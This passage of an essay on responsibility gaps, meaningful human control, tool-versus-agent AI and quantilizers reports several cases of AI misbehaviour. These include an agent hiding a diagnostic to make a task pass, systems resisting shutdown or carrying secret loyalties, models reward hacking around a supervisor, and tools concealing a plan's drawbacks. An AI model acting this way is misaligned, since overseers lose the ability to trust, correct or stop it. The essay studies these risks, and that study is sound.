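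Blame can also shift to the person affected by a system's decision. Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2022), in *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms*, argue that automatic explanations may encourage this. Suppose a letter tells a claimant that she would have kept her payment if she had reported her hours every week. The letter implies that she controlled the outcome, although the designers decided that weekly reports would count and what the letter would mention. Reasons help her object only if someone with the power to change the decision will listen to her reply.

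### Tracking and tracing

If gaps and crumple zones both come from a mismatch between responsibility and control, one remedy is to design systems that keep responsibility and control with the same people. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, developed an account of meaningful human control for the debate about autonomous weapons, but meant it to apply more widely. They argue that having a person "in the loop" is not enough, because somebody who presses a button whenever a light goes on is in the loop but controls nothing that matters. They propose two necessary conditions for meaningful control.

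The tracking condition requires a system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it and to the facts those reasons depend on. The test, adapted from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, is whether the system would have acted differently if the reasons or facts had been different. For example, an image classifier distinguished wolves from huskies without error, but it was detecting the snow that appeared in most of the wolf photographs, so it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. Similarly, software that flags families who move house often might catch a lot of fraud and still fail to track it, because it would also flag a mother who keeps moving to escape a violent partner.

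The tracing condition requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to understand both what it can do and that others may rightly blame them for its effects. The idea comes from cases such as drunk driving. A driver may be too drunk to control the car when it crashes, but responsibility traces back to the decision to drink.

One person must both understand how the system behaves and accept responsibility for its decisions. The contractors who wrote the benefits software may know that it misreads irregular earnings but assume that the office will deal with this. The managers may accept responsibility for every decision but believe that the software is accurate. Together they have the necessary knowledge and willingness, but neither group meets the condition. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe the same pattern among programmers and military commanders and call it a responsibility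 gap.

Their account supports limits even for intelligent machines. They suggest that a self-driving car that cannot deal safely with cyclists may still be under meaningful human control if it has a separate lane. The system has to track fewer reasons in a narrower environment.

The account leaves open whose reasons should count, and it allows that a system can be under meaningful human control while pursuing a bad goal. A minister who wants to discourage valid claims and knowingly buys software that does so satisfies both conditions. Meaningful human control gives the public somebody to hold responsible, which is valuable, but it does not make the decisions fair.

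### Four design properties

Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, tried to turn the two conditions into properties that engineers can design for:

- The system has an explicit "moral operational design domain", which states what it ought to do as well as what it can do, and it stays within that domain.
- The people and the AI have compatible representations of the task, the situation and each other's limits.
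- The people have enough ability and authority to act on their responsibility.
- Each action of the AI is linked to human decisions. People who make those decisions know at the time that they are responsible, and an investigator can later work back from an outcome to the decisions that led to it.

The third property includes the useful rule that nobody should have more responsibility than authority, or more authority than ability. One of the paper's scenarios concerns software that scores job applicants on their facial expressions, choice of words and tone of voice in a recorded interview. Neither the applicants nor the employer learns how it computes the scores. A manager who just signs off its recommendations has the authority to hire but has lost the ability to assess the applicants.

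The researchers, who came from engineering, philosophy, design and other fields, identified the properties through structured brainstorming and illustrated them with two scenarios. The list is therefore a reasoned proposal that does not show how much each property would improve decisions in a working office.

### The benefits office under the two conditions

The two conditions give different results for the four versions of the benefits office.

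| Version | Does the outcome track the relevant reasons? | Who understands the system and can answer for it? |
|---|---|---|
| (a) summarises | Yes, unless the summary omits the fact that matters | The clerk, if she can open the full file |
| (b) recommends | Only if the clerk would notice a case that needs a different answer | The clerk, if she knows the system's weaknesses and has time to act on them |
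| (c) decides, subject to appeal | For reasons the designers foresaw; others count only on appeal | The official who approved the system, if she understood it; the appeal body for cases it hears |
| (d) decides and stops payment | As in (c), but the claimant's own reasons count only after the loss | The same people as in (c) |

Version (b) is the most likely to produce a moral crumple zone, because a clerk with a high daily quota has the authority to reject a recommendation but not the ability to check it. Under the rule that responsibility should not exceed ability, she is responsible only for what she could have noticed in the time she had, and the manager who set the quota is responsible for the rest.

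The conditions barely distinguish (c) from (d), because the same people designed and approved the software in both. The theory doesn't account for the timing of the payment because it begins with whether the people who run a system control it. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues partly correct this by including job applicants' reasons, such as a wish to decide how they present themselves. But an office's managers could still be firmly in control while claimants have no effective way to object, so a right of appeal needs its own defence.

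### Correcting a model and holding someone accountable

Suppose the software wrongly stops a payment and engineers retrain it. DeBardeleben, a researcher at Los Alamos National Laboratory, argues that retraining does not hold the system accountable. A clerk knows before she acts that she could lose her job for abusing her position, and that knowledge can change what she does. A model has no job or reputation to lose. Retraining is engineering feedback that may improve its later decisions, but the model had no personal stake in the decision to stop the payment.

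DeBardeleben gives the example of an agent assigned to rescue a failed physics simulation. The agent could make the program finish by loosening a numerical tolerance or by removing the diagnostic that reveals the problem. Either change would complete the task but hide evidence the scientists need. A scientist might be tempted to do the same, but would know that colleagues could find out.

DeBardeleben largely agrees with the objection that nobody holds an autopilot accountable either, and that making companies liable for their products is enough. But he points out that liability takes effect after the harm. To prevent the harm, a company has to act on its liability beforehand, through controls such as narrow permissions, reversible actions and a reviewer independent of whatever proposed the action. He also considers giving AI systems something to lose, but warns that a system with a strong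 interest in its own survival might hide its defects or resist being shut down.

The distinction is sound, though it is easy to overestimate how much accountability improves people's decisions. The threat of punishment discourages deliberate shortcuts much more than honest mistakes. It can also make officials defensive. A clerk who expects trouble over every overpayment, but none over a wrongful refusal, has a reason to refuse doubtful claims. A model has no career to protect, so it lacks that motive. DeBardeleben's practical conclusion still holds. He would allow a system that only summarises logs to run with light controls, and would require much more of one that can make changes that are hard to undo.

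Babushkina, a philosopher at the University of Twente, also focuses on the moment of decision rather than on blame after a harm. She imagines someone who must choose whether to adopt an unseen animal and knows only an AI system's estimate of the probability that it is a dog. In her view, the person remains responsible for evaluating the reasons to believe that output because the AI, unlike a gun to the head, leaves them free and able to look for more information. This seems right for someone adopting a pet but is less convincing for a clerk who sees only a score, unless the office gives her the file and the time to read it.

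### Bearing the moral weight

Most of these arguments concern decisions that go wrong. Susienka, in *Bearing the Moral Weight* (2026), argues that something is lost when a machine makes certain decisions, even if it always reaches the same conclusion a human expert would.

The argument starts from the duties that come with a role, such as a judge's duties to the particular defendant in court or a doctor's to a particular patient. These include what the philosopher Stephen Darwall called recognition respect, which people deserve simply because they are moral agents. Susienka holds that when a decision will change someone's life, recognition respect requires a person to "bear the moral weight" of it by endorsing the decision for that individual, knowing what it will mean for their life. In her view, an AI system cannot do this because it has no self-consciousness and does not share human vulnerability.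 A person who only reads out the system's conclusion does not do it either, because they have not made the decision their own.

Susienka argues that delegation also harms the people who delegate. Having to impose a harsh sentence in person reminds judges to ask whether the law is right, and they may stop asking if software applies it for them. She draws on John Dewey, who thought democracy depends on citizens' sense of "effective responsibility" for their society. She concludes that people have a right to a human decision in at least some high-stakes cases, and that the public should deliberate about which ones.

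Susienka's objection, like Weizenbaum's, applies even to a machine that works properly, but her appeal to roles makes it more precise. People are not owed recognition when they use a lift or when a program sorts their letters, whereas the right she describes could plausibly apply to a decision to stop a family's only income.

Susienka's argument also counts against many human institutions. A clerk who stamps three hundred files a day does not bear the moral weight of any of them, so an office that keeps human clerks but also keeps such quotas does not meet her standard. The clerk need not do all the analysis. She could read a recommendation, check it against the file, speak to the claimant and then decide for herself. On this reading, dignity requires limiting the system's authority and giving the clerk enough time, but it does not require limiting the software's capability. Susienka doubts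 that a power to override is enough, since officials under pressure will seldom use it.

The choice is harder when the machine is more accurate. Suppose that clerks wrongly stop eight payments in every thousand and the software wrongly stops five. Using clerks would give all thousand families the respect of a human decision, but three more would wrongly lose their income. Susienka accepts that AI may sometimes be the best option overall, and that someone who has suffered from biased officials may prefer it. One compromise would be to let claimants choose, but they would need to know both error rates to choose sensibly.

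### Three critics of the gap

In *Responding to the (techno) Responsibility Gap(s)*, Friedman sorts philosophers into those who doubt that responsibility gaps exist, those who think they exist but are little cause for worry, and those who are worried. Three critics from the first two groups reject different steps in the argument for worrying.

Daniel Tigard's *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021) argues that moral responsibility is a dynamic and flexible process that can take in new technologies. Tigard therefore denies that Matthias's premises leave nobody and nothing to hold responsible. People already adjust what they expect of children, companies and strangers, and they could work out how to demand answers about a machine and respond to its failures. DeBardeleben's distinction counts against any version of this view that treats correcting a machine as equivalent to holding a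 person accountable. If Tigard is right, there is no gap for limits to close, but limits may still be necessary to make the flexible process work, because anyone who demands an answer needs records, a person to ask and a decision that someone can still change.

Peter Königs, in *Artificial Intelligence and Responsibility Gaps* (2022), asks when responsibility gaps are supposed to occur and why they would matter. The first question challenges Matthias's second premise. Someone who knowingly releases an unpredictable but unintelligent device in a crowded street is responsible for the injuries, even though nobody could have predicted who would be hurt. Defenders of the gap have to explain why a machine's ability to learn should excuse its owner. The second question concerns Matthias's premise that a gap is a serious problem, which he hardly defends. If compensation, insurance and safety rules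 all work, it is not obvious what a victim lacks when there is nobody to blame.

Königs's challenge is a good one, and it leads to a better case for limits. An office can justify a limit by the wrongful decisions it prevents, or by the chance it gives people to object, without proving that a responsibility gap exists. On his view, a limit would be hard to defend if its only purpose were to ensure that there is always somebody to blame. Susienka could answer that the family lacks recognition, which insurance cannot provide, but that is a different complaint from Matthias's.

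John Danaher accepts that responsibility gaps occur but denies that they are always bad. *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022) concerns choices in which every option wrongs somebody, so even a good decision leaves guilt. People cope by pretending the choice was easy, by passing it to someone else, or by making it and suffering for it. A machine could make such a choice without suffering. If two equally desperate families apply to the benefits office and it has money for only one more emergency grant, letting software choose may be kinder than making a clerk live with the decision.

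Danaher and Susienka disagree here, since he welcomes relief from a burden that she says somebody owes it to the family to carry. Both could accept a division of labour in which people decide openly how much money to provide and which needs come first, and a machine or a lottery breaks ties. The danger is that officials have an interest in calling ordinary choices tragic. A shortage of emergency grants may result from last year's budget, and whoever set that budget should answer for it. If Danaher is right, limits on AI systems should be selective, and people should keep the authority to decide which choices count as tragic.

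### The power to refuse

Another argument for limits, independent of responsibility gaps, is that people can refuse to carry out decisions. Rulers who wanted to do something most people would hate have needed soldiers, tax collectors and clerks, any of whom might refuse, delay or talk to a journalist. Firms have needed employees, who could strike or resign. When hardliners tried to seize power in Moscow in August 1991, elite troops declined to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within days.

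Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, argue that AI could remove this check by doing the work of the people who might refuse. They are particularly concerned that AI systems could be loyal to the head of an institution rather than to the law, that someone could build secret loyalties into them, or that a small group could have sole access to the most powerful ones. Their remedies include training AI systems to refuse to help with a coup, auditing them for hidden loyalties, and sharing access to powerful capabilities among several bodies.

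In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe a slower process that needs no plotters. They argue that states and economies serve human interests partly because they depend on human work and cooperation. A government that raises most of its revenue from wages has a practical reason to keep its workers healthy, educated and reasonably content. If AI does most of the work, that reason weakens, and people have less leverage to defend the legal rights they still have. Losses in one area also spread to others, as when firms enriched by automation use the money to influence the law.

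The benefits office is a small-scale example of the mechanism. Suppose a minister secretly wants to stop payments in a district that voted for the opposition. In versions (a) and (b), many clerks would have to process the cancellations, and any of them could refuse or tell a newspaper. In version (d), one technician could stop the payments by changing a setting.

One reply is that officials seldom refuse, and sometimes refuse for bad reasons. Ordinary people have staffed many cruel regimes. In 1957 the governor of Arkansas defied a federal court by using the National Guard to keep nine black students out of a school in Little Rock. President Eisenhower eventually sent federal troops, who escorted the students inside. The episode suggests that a higher authority can overcome a bad refusal if enough people cooperate. The possibility of refusal is a check because it makes extreme actions difficult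 without the consent of many people, even if some of them have poor judgement.

Another reply is that AI systems could refuse instead, as Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar themselves propose. A well-trained system might reject every unlawful order, whereas clerks differ in courage. But whoever controls the training could remove the refusal from every copy at once. Persuading or replacing thousands of clerks takes longer, and someone is likely to notice. AI refusals are therefore a useful addition to human ones, but a risky substitute while a few people can change them in private.

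Critics of the gradual version can point out that people would keep their votes and property, and could use capable AI advisers to defend their interests. States that live on oil revenue offer an imperfect comparison, since they too depend less on taxing their citizens' work. Several give their citizens little say in government. Norway remains a democracy, but it had democratic institutions before it found oil. This suggests that countries should secure their citizens' rights before they automate. The comparison is speculative, though, because no state has yet been able to do without most of its people's work.

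The political argument supports limits on authority where the need for mass cooperation restrains power, as in policing, taxation, elections and benefits. It gives no reason to restrict a program that reads postcodes. It holds even if Tigard, Königs and Danaher are all correct and the machine judges individual cases better than people do, because it depends on how many people must agree before something happens. But keeping those people in their jobs is not enough, because a clerk who approves files without reading them would also approve the minister's list.

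## Proposals to build limited tools instead of autonomous agents

A clerk has more reason to read a file if the software leaves the decision to her. Since 2012, several writers have proposed that developers build advanced AI in the same way, as tools that leave decisions and actions to people. Critics think competition will turn these tools into agents anyway.

### Tool AI and bounded services

Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed the idea of tool AI in May 2012. *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* reproduces his example of Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one. A driver who dislikes that route can change the settings or take another road.

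*Tools versus agents* gives Karnofsky's definitions, in which a tool and an agent both begin by calculating which action would maximise some quantity, given the available data. The tool then summarises the calculation for its user, with the likely consequences and the alternatives, whereas the agent carries out the action. Karnofsky's proposal limits the system's authority and protects people's ability to reflect and refuse, since nothing happens until a person has seen the options. It does not limit the optimisation in the first step, as some later ideas do. Quantilizers, for example, pick at random from the better options instead of always taking the best.

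*Tools versus agents* gives the example of a tool asked to prevent human suffering. The tool might list killing everyone alongside curing all diseases, and any user would reject the first plan. A plan with a less obvious drawback is more dangerous. Stuart Armstrong, whom Gwern Branwen cites in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), noted that the tool's summary of a plan might omit the drawback or present the plan in the most attractive light. The user could still refuse the plan but would see no reason to.

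Karnofsky expected tools to be the normal form of advanced AI. For about a decade he was roughly right. The first version of ChatGPT, released in 2022, could only display text. By 2025 the leading developers, including Anthropic, which Karnofsky joined that year, were also selling agents.

Eric Drexler, an engineer at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, wanted to limit tasks as well as authority. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) he argued that AI could surpass people in every field without anyone building a single all-purpose agent. Developers would offer many services, each with a defined job and limited time and computing power. One service might design a bridge and another look for faults in the design. People would compare rival proposals and read independent criticism of them before choosing, so the arrangement mainly protects human reflection.

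The weak point is that bounded services can be linked into a system that acts without a human decision. A benefits office could buy one service that reads forms, another that checks incomes and another that sends letters, then link them so that the system processes a form and cancels the person's benefits without anyone deciding to.

By 2026 many agents had a structure similar to Drexler's design. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026) reports on a three-day workshop of thirty experts in Valencia. It describes agents assembled from a base model, coordinating software, plug-ins, search systems and sub-agents, often from different suppliers. A supervisor may see only the final output when the mistake happened several steps earlier, and another company may hold the logs. These are expert judgements rather than measurements, but they suggest a drawback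 of Drexler's design, which is that dividing work among services can also divide responsibility for it.

### A predictor without goals

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, and his colleagues proposed Scientist AI, a system with no goals of its own. One part generates theories that could explain the available data. The other answers questions by weighing those theories by probability, so the answer is uncertain when plausible theories disagree. The designers limit what the system pursues as well as what it can do. They hope to protect reflection by giving people explanations and honest estimates from a system that isn't trying to bring about a particular outcome.

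Scientist AI could also check an agent's actions. It would estimate the probability that a proposed action would cause harm, and other software would block the action if the estimate exceeded a set limit. That limit has to be very low for agents that take many steps. If each of the roughly 17,600 actions in the Hugging Face break-in had carried just under a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing harm, a guardrail with a limit of 1 in 10,000 would have allowed them all, and they would have caused nearly two harms on average. Someone must also decide what counts as harm. A guardrail in the benefits office would not block actions that wrongly stopped payments unless its designers had counted this as harm.

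A user could turn even this system into part of an agent by repeatedly asking which next step is most likely to achieve a goal and having another program carry out each answer. The design therefore needs rules about what people may connect to it. In June 2025 Bengio launched LawZero, a non-profit with about $30 million in funding, to develop the idea.

### Stopping short of full autonomy

Two other proposals from 2025 would forbid or restrict the most autonomous systems and leave developers free to build the rest. Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh, Sasha Luccioni and Giada Pistilli, all then at Hugging Face, made the simpler proposal in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*. They set out a scale of autonomy that starts with systems in which the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. Further up, the model chooses which tools to use and whether to continue,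 and at the top it writes and runs new code without fixed constraints. They argued that each step up increases the risks to people because users give up more control, and that developers should not build systems at the top level.

These proposals limit an AI system's authority so that people can still notice an error and intervene. They cite a case from 1980, when American computers showed more than two thousand Soviet missiles on their way. Officers compared the warning with other systems and found that it was false.

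Coding agents now write and run their own programs, usually inside a sandbox or under a set of permissions. Whether they count as fully autonomous depends on how well those constraints hold, and the Hugging Face break-in showed that they can fail. In 2026 work with Passi, Mitchell and Ghosh argued that people also stop checking agents that ask for approval, which is a reason to doubt that stopping just short of full autonomy is enough.

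In *Keep the Future Human*, Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who directs the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, objected to systems that combine high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence. Under his proposal, developers could still build systems with one or two of these qualities. A driverless car is autonomous but can only drive, and a program that predicts the shapes of proteins is highly capable but narrow and passive.

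Aguirre proposed enforcing this partly by limiting computing power, with a cap of 10²⁷ calculations for training a model and 10²⁰ calculations per second for running one. A computer working at the second limit would take about four months to reach the first. He also wanted developers of systems with all three qualities to be liable for harm even if they weren't negligent. Other developers would face lighter rules. The caps are a crude measure because better methods let developers get the same ability from fewer calculations, so governments would have to keep lowering them. Liability fits his aim more closely because it makes the dangerous combination of qualities expensive to build.

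The other proposals mostly protect the person using a system, while Aguirre's protects a society's chance to decide whether to build certain systems at all. In October 2025 his institute organised a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability, until scientists broadly agreed that it would be safe and the public strongly supported it. More than 100,000 people signed. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made a milder proposal in September 2026. According to Herrera (2026), in *Microsoft AI chief*, he wanted companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards that would limit the rate of unchecked progress. Such standards would still leave companies free to build fully autonomous systems eventually.

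### Humanist superintelligence

Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, tried to combine limits on AI systems with the race to make them more capable. In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (Suleyman, 2025), he proposed systems that exceed human ability in particular fields but have "real restrictions on autonomy". He wanted people to stay in control and to have room to keep improving and trying things for themselves. *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge* (Albergotti, 2025) reported that Microsoft would accept less than maximum capability to achieve this.

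Suleyman's main example was medical diagnosis. Microsoft's system solved 85% of a set of difficult published cases, while doctors solved about 20%. The doctors had to work without colleagues or reference books, which makes the gap look larger than it would be in a hospital. The system was limited to diagnosis, but it got its best result by coordinating copies of o3, a general-purpose model from OpenAI. Suleyman's first example of a useful product, a companion that helps everyone learn, work and get things done, is not limited to one field.

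In September 2026, Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its models for public comment. According to Revell's *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (2026), the 37-page code is meant to guide development from 2027. Deccan Chronicle's *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (2026) reports that the code would require the company's AI never to resist correction or shutdown and to communicate in ways people can understand. These rules would help people object to what the AI does, but it is hard to guarantee that a system will accept shutdown. Researchers study this problem with a model called the off-switch game.

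Microsoft AI's emphasis has moved from how much a system may do to how it should behave while doing it. The website that carries its *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* lists specialised models for transcription, images and speech, but also a coding model that Microsoft advertises as "agentic". Suleyman had already written that developers of less safe systems might be able to move faster, and that only coordination between companies and governments could solve the problem.

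### Why tools might turn into agents

Branwen, an independent writer, argued in 2016 that this pressure would defeat tool AI. His case has five steps:

1. People want results more than advice. A driver wants to arrive, and good directions are only a means to that.
2. A person who must approve every action slows the system down, and this matters more as the software gets faster.
3. As the software improves, the person eventually introduces more errors than they catch.
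4. Agents also learn better, because they can choose which data to study, how much computation to spend on a question and which experiments to run.
5. Users of agents will therefore outcompete users of tools, and somebody will always have a reason to turn a tool into an agent.

The second step follows from Amdahl's law, a rule about speeding up one part of a process. If a person accounts for a fraction *h* of the total time, even infinitely fast software can make the process at most 1/*h* times as fast. Suppose the benefits software takes eight minutes per file and the clerk takes two. Removing the clerk cuts the time from ten minutes to eight. If better software takes two seconds, removing her cuts the time from 122 seconds to two, which makes the office 61 times as fast. The faster software therefore makes it far more tempting to abolish her check, even though the check takes no longer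 than before.

Branwen illustrated the third step with a form of chess in which people play with computer help. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, people contributed by choosing among several programs' suggestions. From about 2007, he wrote, players increasingly won because their human opponent had made a mistake, sometimes just by clicking on the wrong square.

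The fourth step rests on a short proof. An agent can choose to only answer questions, in which case it is a tool. The best agent must therefore be at least as good as the best tool, provided it has enough data to learn when acting is useless. Acting often helps. For example, researchers who adjust a medical trial as results arrive can often finish with a fraction of the patients a fixed plan would require.

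This proof covers less than it seems to because Branwen defines actions broadly. They include a model concentrating its computation on one part of a picture and a training program selecting the next example, neither of which requires authority over the outside world. A company could let a model choose what to study during training and then sell a version that only displays text. Branwen's argument is stronger where learning requires experiments, because a system that must wait for people to run them will learn more slowly.

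### Agents in 2025 and 2026

The forecast about learning has had mixed results. GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI announced in 2020, became remarkably capable by predicting a fixed body of text, without choosing its own data. Developers later improved such models by rewarding them for solving problems and using software tools, which is closer to what Branwen had in mind. He also concluded from GPT-3 that a model trained only to predict text could imitate an agent. In March 2023, about two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4, a developer published AutoGPT, which used this ability by feeding the model's answers back to it as instructions for the next step. The program often repeated itself without making progress, but it took very little work to build.

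Branwen's economic forecast has proved more accurate. In 2025 OpenAI released an agent that operates a web browser, and Anthropic released one that edits and runs code. Jenkins and colleagues cite the popularity of OpenClaw, an agent that people run for themselves, as evidence of a shift from passive help to independent action. By September 2026 Anthropic's model, Claude, was writing more than 90% of the company's code, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026). Developers have mostly chosen agents over tools for this work.

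However, software is a favourable case for agents because programmers can test code automatically and restore an earlier version if something breaks. A benefits office has no automatic test for whether a decision was fair, and restoring a payment does not undo a month without food. Chess is also a favourable case because both players agree on what winning means. A person who cannot improve on an agent's chess moves may still be the only one in a position to say that an office is pursuing the wrong aim.

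Speed can also be expensive. Branwen mentions Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost roughly $440 million in about 45 minutes in 2012 because of faulty software. He considers this the predictable result of a market in which a firm with many human checks could not compete. But the firm nearly collapsed, so a slower system might have been better for its owners and everyone else.

A prediction that competition will reward agents is also not a reason to accept them. Factory owners once profited from leaving machines unguarded, until laws made that costly. Branwen allows that regulation and the fear of rare disasters may slow or stop the spread of agents, though he thinks the competitive pressure to build them will remain. Aguirre's liability rule would act directly on that pressure, and Bengio's guardrail would work even if agents became common. A proposal that relies only on developers' restraint,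 as Karnofsky's did, is the most vulnerable to that pressure.

### Control through ordinary institutions

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think people can keep control of AI without such drastic measures. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they compare AI with electricity and the internet, which transformed society but remained tools. They treat inventing methods, developing products and adopting those products as separate stages, and expect the full economic effects to take decades, which would give firms, courts and regulators time to adapt. More and more of people's work would consist of controlling AI.

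Narayanan and Kapoor reject the idea that AI determines its own future, so they would not accept Branwen's conclusion that agents must replace tools. They also warn that drastic measures against superintelligence could make matters worse if AI turns out to be an ordinary technology. This warning counts against Aguirre's caps more than against a rule that one office must keep paying claimants during an appeal.

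Narayanan and Kapoor's view fits the history of many dangerous machines, but ordinary institutions often learn slowly. Hospitals were still using the Therac-25 in January 1987, about nineteen months after its first overdose. If AI systems keep changing every few months, an institution may not finish correcting one system before its users move on to the next. AI companies' rapid adoption of coding agents makes this worry more serious, though a company that builds agents is bound to adopt them earlier than a hospital or a welfare office. Narayanan and Kapoor say their essay describes the outcome they consider typical, and they do not try to predict what would follow a much more advanced AI.

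### The dispute of November 2026

Others in the industry do expect superintelligence, and some of them think people should eventually hand decisions over to it. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, Axios, 25 November 2026) reported that this view was common inside Anthropic. Unnamed sources told Mills that some employees thought humanity would, and in many cases should, safely transfer authority to such systems. These employees reasoned that once AI can prevent disasters or cure diseases better than anyone else, refusing to hand over control becomes irrational or even unethical.

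Mills also quoted Amodei's public remarks. In February, Amodei said of "life-critical, safety-critical cases" that "we really want to turn it over". In 2024 he suggested that AI systems might one day lead research projects and give orders to human scientists. He also said there would be many cases in which people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that nobody should accept a "handover" of society to AI, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he wanted people to have agency over the future.

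Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted to surrender human free will. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that he accused the report of confusing AI governing society with AI completing a task from beginning to end, such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software. He said he opposes the first, even if it would be more efficient, because AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes. *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he called his view of the second "mixed".

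Axios stood by its report, and The Straits Times observed that Amodei had not addressed his earlier remarks. Those remarks are on record, but the account of opinion inside Anthropic relies on anonymous sources. The rivals' stated positions are closer than their quarrel makes them seem. Castro notes that Altman had also called a gradual handover of society's future a "terrible idea". Amodei complained that some executives repeat slogans about human control without changing what they build, and Constantin reports that Suleyman agreed with him. The complaint is fair, since all of their companies are automating increasingly complex work.

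### Can people separate governing from completing a task?

Passing a law is clearly governing and translating a letter is clearly a task, but a task can become a way of governing when one system performs it for everybody. Deciding a single benefit claim looks like a task. If the same software decides every claim in the country, however, its treatment of irregular earnings becomes national policy, whatever the legislature intended. Branwen gives the example of a navigation program, which is not an agent. It only answers each driver's question, but when thousands of drivers follow it, it can send heavy traffic down streets whose residents had no say in the matter.

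Amodei's own exceptions show that his distinction is not enough. He thinks society may need to limit the use of AI to build the next generation of AI, and to slow some deployments so that people can adjust to losing their jobs. Writing code for a new model and accounting are both tasks. His reason for limiting them is their combined effect on people who never agreed to it, so he is already using a second test.

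That test would depend on whether a decision binds people who cannot decline it, and whether anyone can reverse it before they suffer harm. Software that suggests a cancer drug does well on both counts, because regulators, doctors and patients can still refuse the drug. A driverless car does worse, since pedestrians did not choose it and nobody can reverse a collision. Societies deal with the same problem in human drivers by licensing them. A public body can likewise decide where driverless cars may go and withdraw its permission, so that each car completes its task within limits that people set and can change.

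In the benefits office, version (c), in which the software decides but payments continue during an appeal, can pass this test if the appeal body has real power. Version (d), which stops payments at once, fails it. An office could switch from (c) to (d) by changing a single setting, and its managers might regard that as routine maintenance. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, whom Castro quotes, fears that people will lose control in much this way as finance, politics and science become too complicated for anyone to follow. To keep AI from governing by accident, someone outside the office would need to review such changes before they take effect and understand the system well enough to recognise the ones that matter.

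## Formal models and tests of limited optimisation

A reviewer can reject a bad procedure only if she recognises it as bad. Some researchers have therefore looked for ways to limit how hard a system optimises, so that it is less likely to find harmful procedures. Others have worked out when a machine should wait for a person's approval. Their models are far simpler than a benefits office, but they show the advantages and drawbacks of limiting a system.

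### Cases closed and correct decisions

Suppose the benefits office receives 100 claims a day and its managers measure success by the number of cases closed. The software can follow one of three procedures, with these invented results:

| Procedure | Cases closed | Correct decisions | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read every document | 40 | 38 | 2 |
| Read only what bears on doubtful points | 80 | 72 | 8 |
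| Refuse any claim with a document missing, approve the rest | 100 | 60 | 40 |

The second procedure closes twice as many cases as the first and produces nearly twice as many correct decisions, so the managers have good reason to trust cases closed as a measure. The third closes 20 more cases than the second but produces 12 fewer correct decisions and five times as many wrong ones. Software that maximises cases closed will choose the third, so a weaker optimiser that never found it would have served claimants better.

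Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way the designers would not want. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, tested four language models on small grid puzzles. In one puzzle, a model could reach its goal sooner by crossing a hazard. The score it could see deducted points for crossing the hazard only when a supervisor was present, while a hidden score always deducted them. All four models took the short cut whether or not the supervisor was there. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini averaged 28.09 on the visible score and 13.39 on the hidden one.

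The prompts did not explain the aim of the puzzles, so some of these failures may be misunderstandings. In a boat race puzzle, telling one model to complete laps raised its hidden score from −9.06 to 21.96, though another model reached 48.42 without being told. Çağatan and Zhao also trained smaller models directly on the visible score. The visible score rose, but the hidden score did not improve and sometimes fell.

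### Quantilizers

In a 2016 workshop paper, Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the quantilizer as a way to optimise less hard. A quantilizer starts from actions that people trust, such as those a human official might take, weighted by how likely the official is to take them. It ranks those actions by score, keeps the best fraction *q*, and picks one at random according to the original weights.

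Suppose experienced staff list 1,000 procedures that they consider equally acceptable. They have overlooked that one would cut off thousands of families. It also scores highest, because it closes so many cases. A maximiser always picks that procedure. A 10% quantilizer picks at random from the top 100, so it has a 1 in 100 chance of choosing it. Picking at random from the whole list would lower the chance to 1 in 1,000.

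In this example, the quantilizer is ten times as dangerous as the trusted list, which is the worst it can be. Keeping only the best tenth makes each remaining procedure at most ten times as likely as before, so its contribution to the average harm also grows at most tenfold. In general, keeping the best fraction *q* makes the expected harm at most 1/*q* times that of the trusted range. This limit holds even if nobody knows which procedures are harmful. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which summarises Taylor's work, gives limits of 10 times for the best 10% and 100 times for the best 1%.

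The performance this gives up depends on how the scores are spread. If the 1,000 procedures score 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 1,000, the maximiser gets 1,000 and the quantilizer averages 950.5, a loss of about 5%. But if one procedure is worth more than all the others together, the quantilizer will miss it 99 times in 100, and it has no way to tell whether an exceptional procedure is brilliant or disastrous.

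Taylor also proved that no other method with the same limit on harm achieves a higher expected score. According to *When to use quantilization*, quantilization gives the best guaranteed result if the measure's only fault is to overstate an action's value, while full optimisation has no such guarantee. If the measure also overlooks benefits, a quantilizer may discard the procedures that do the most good.

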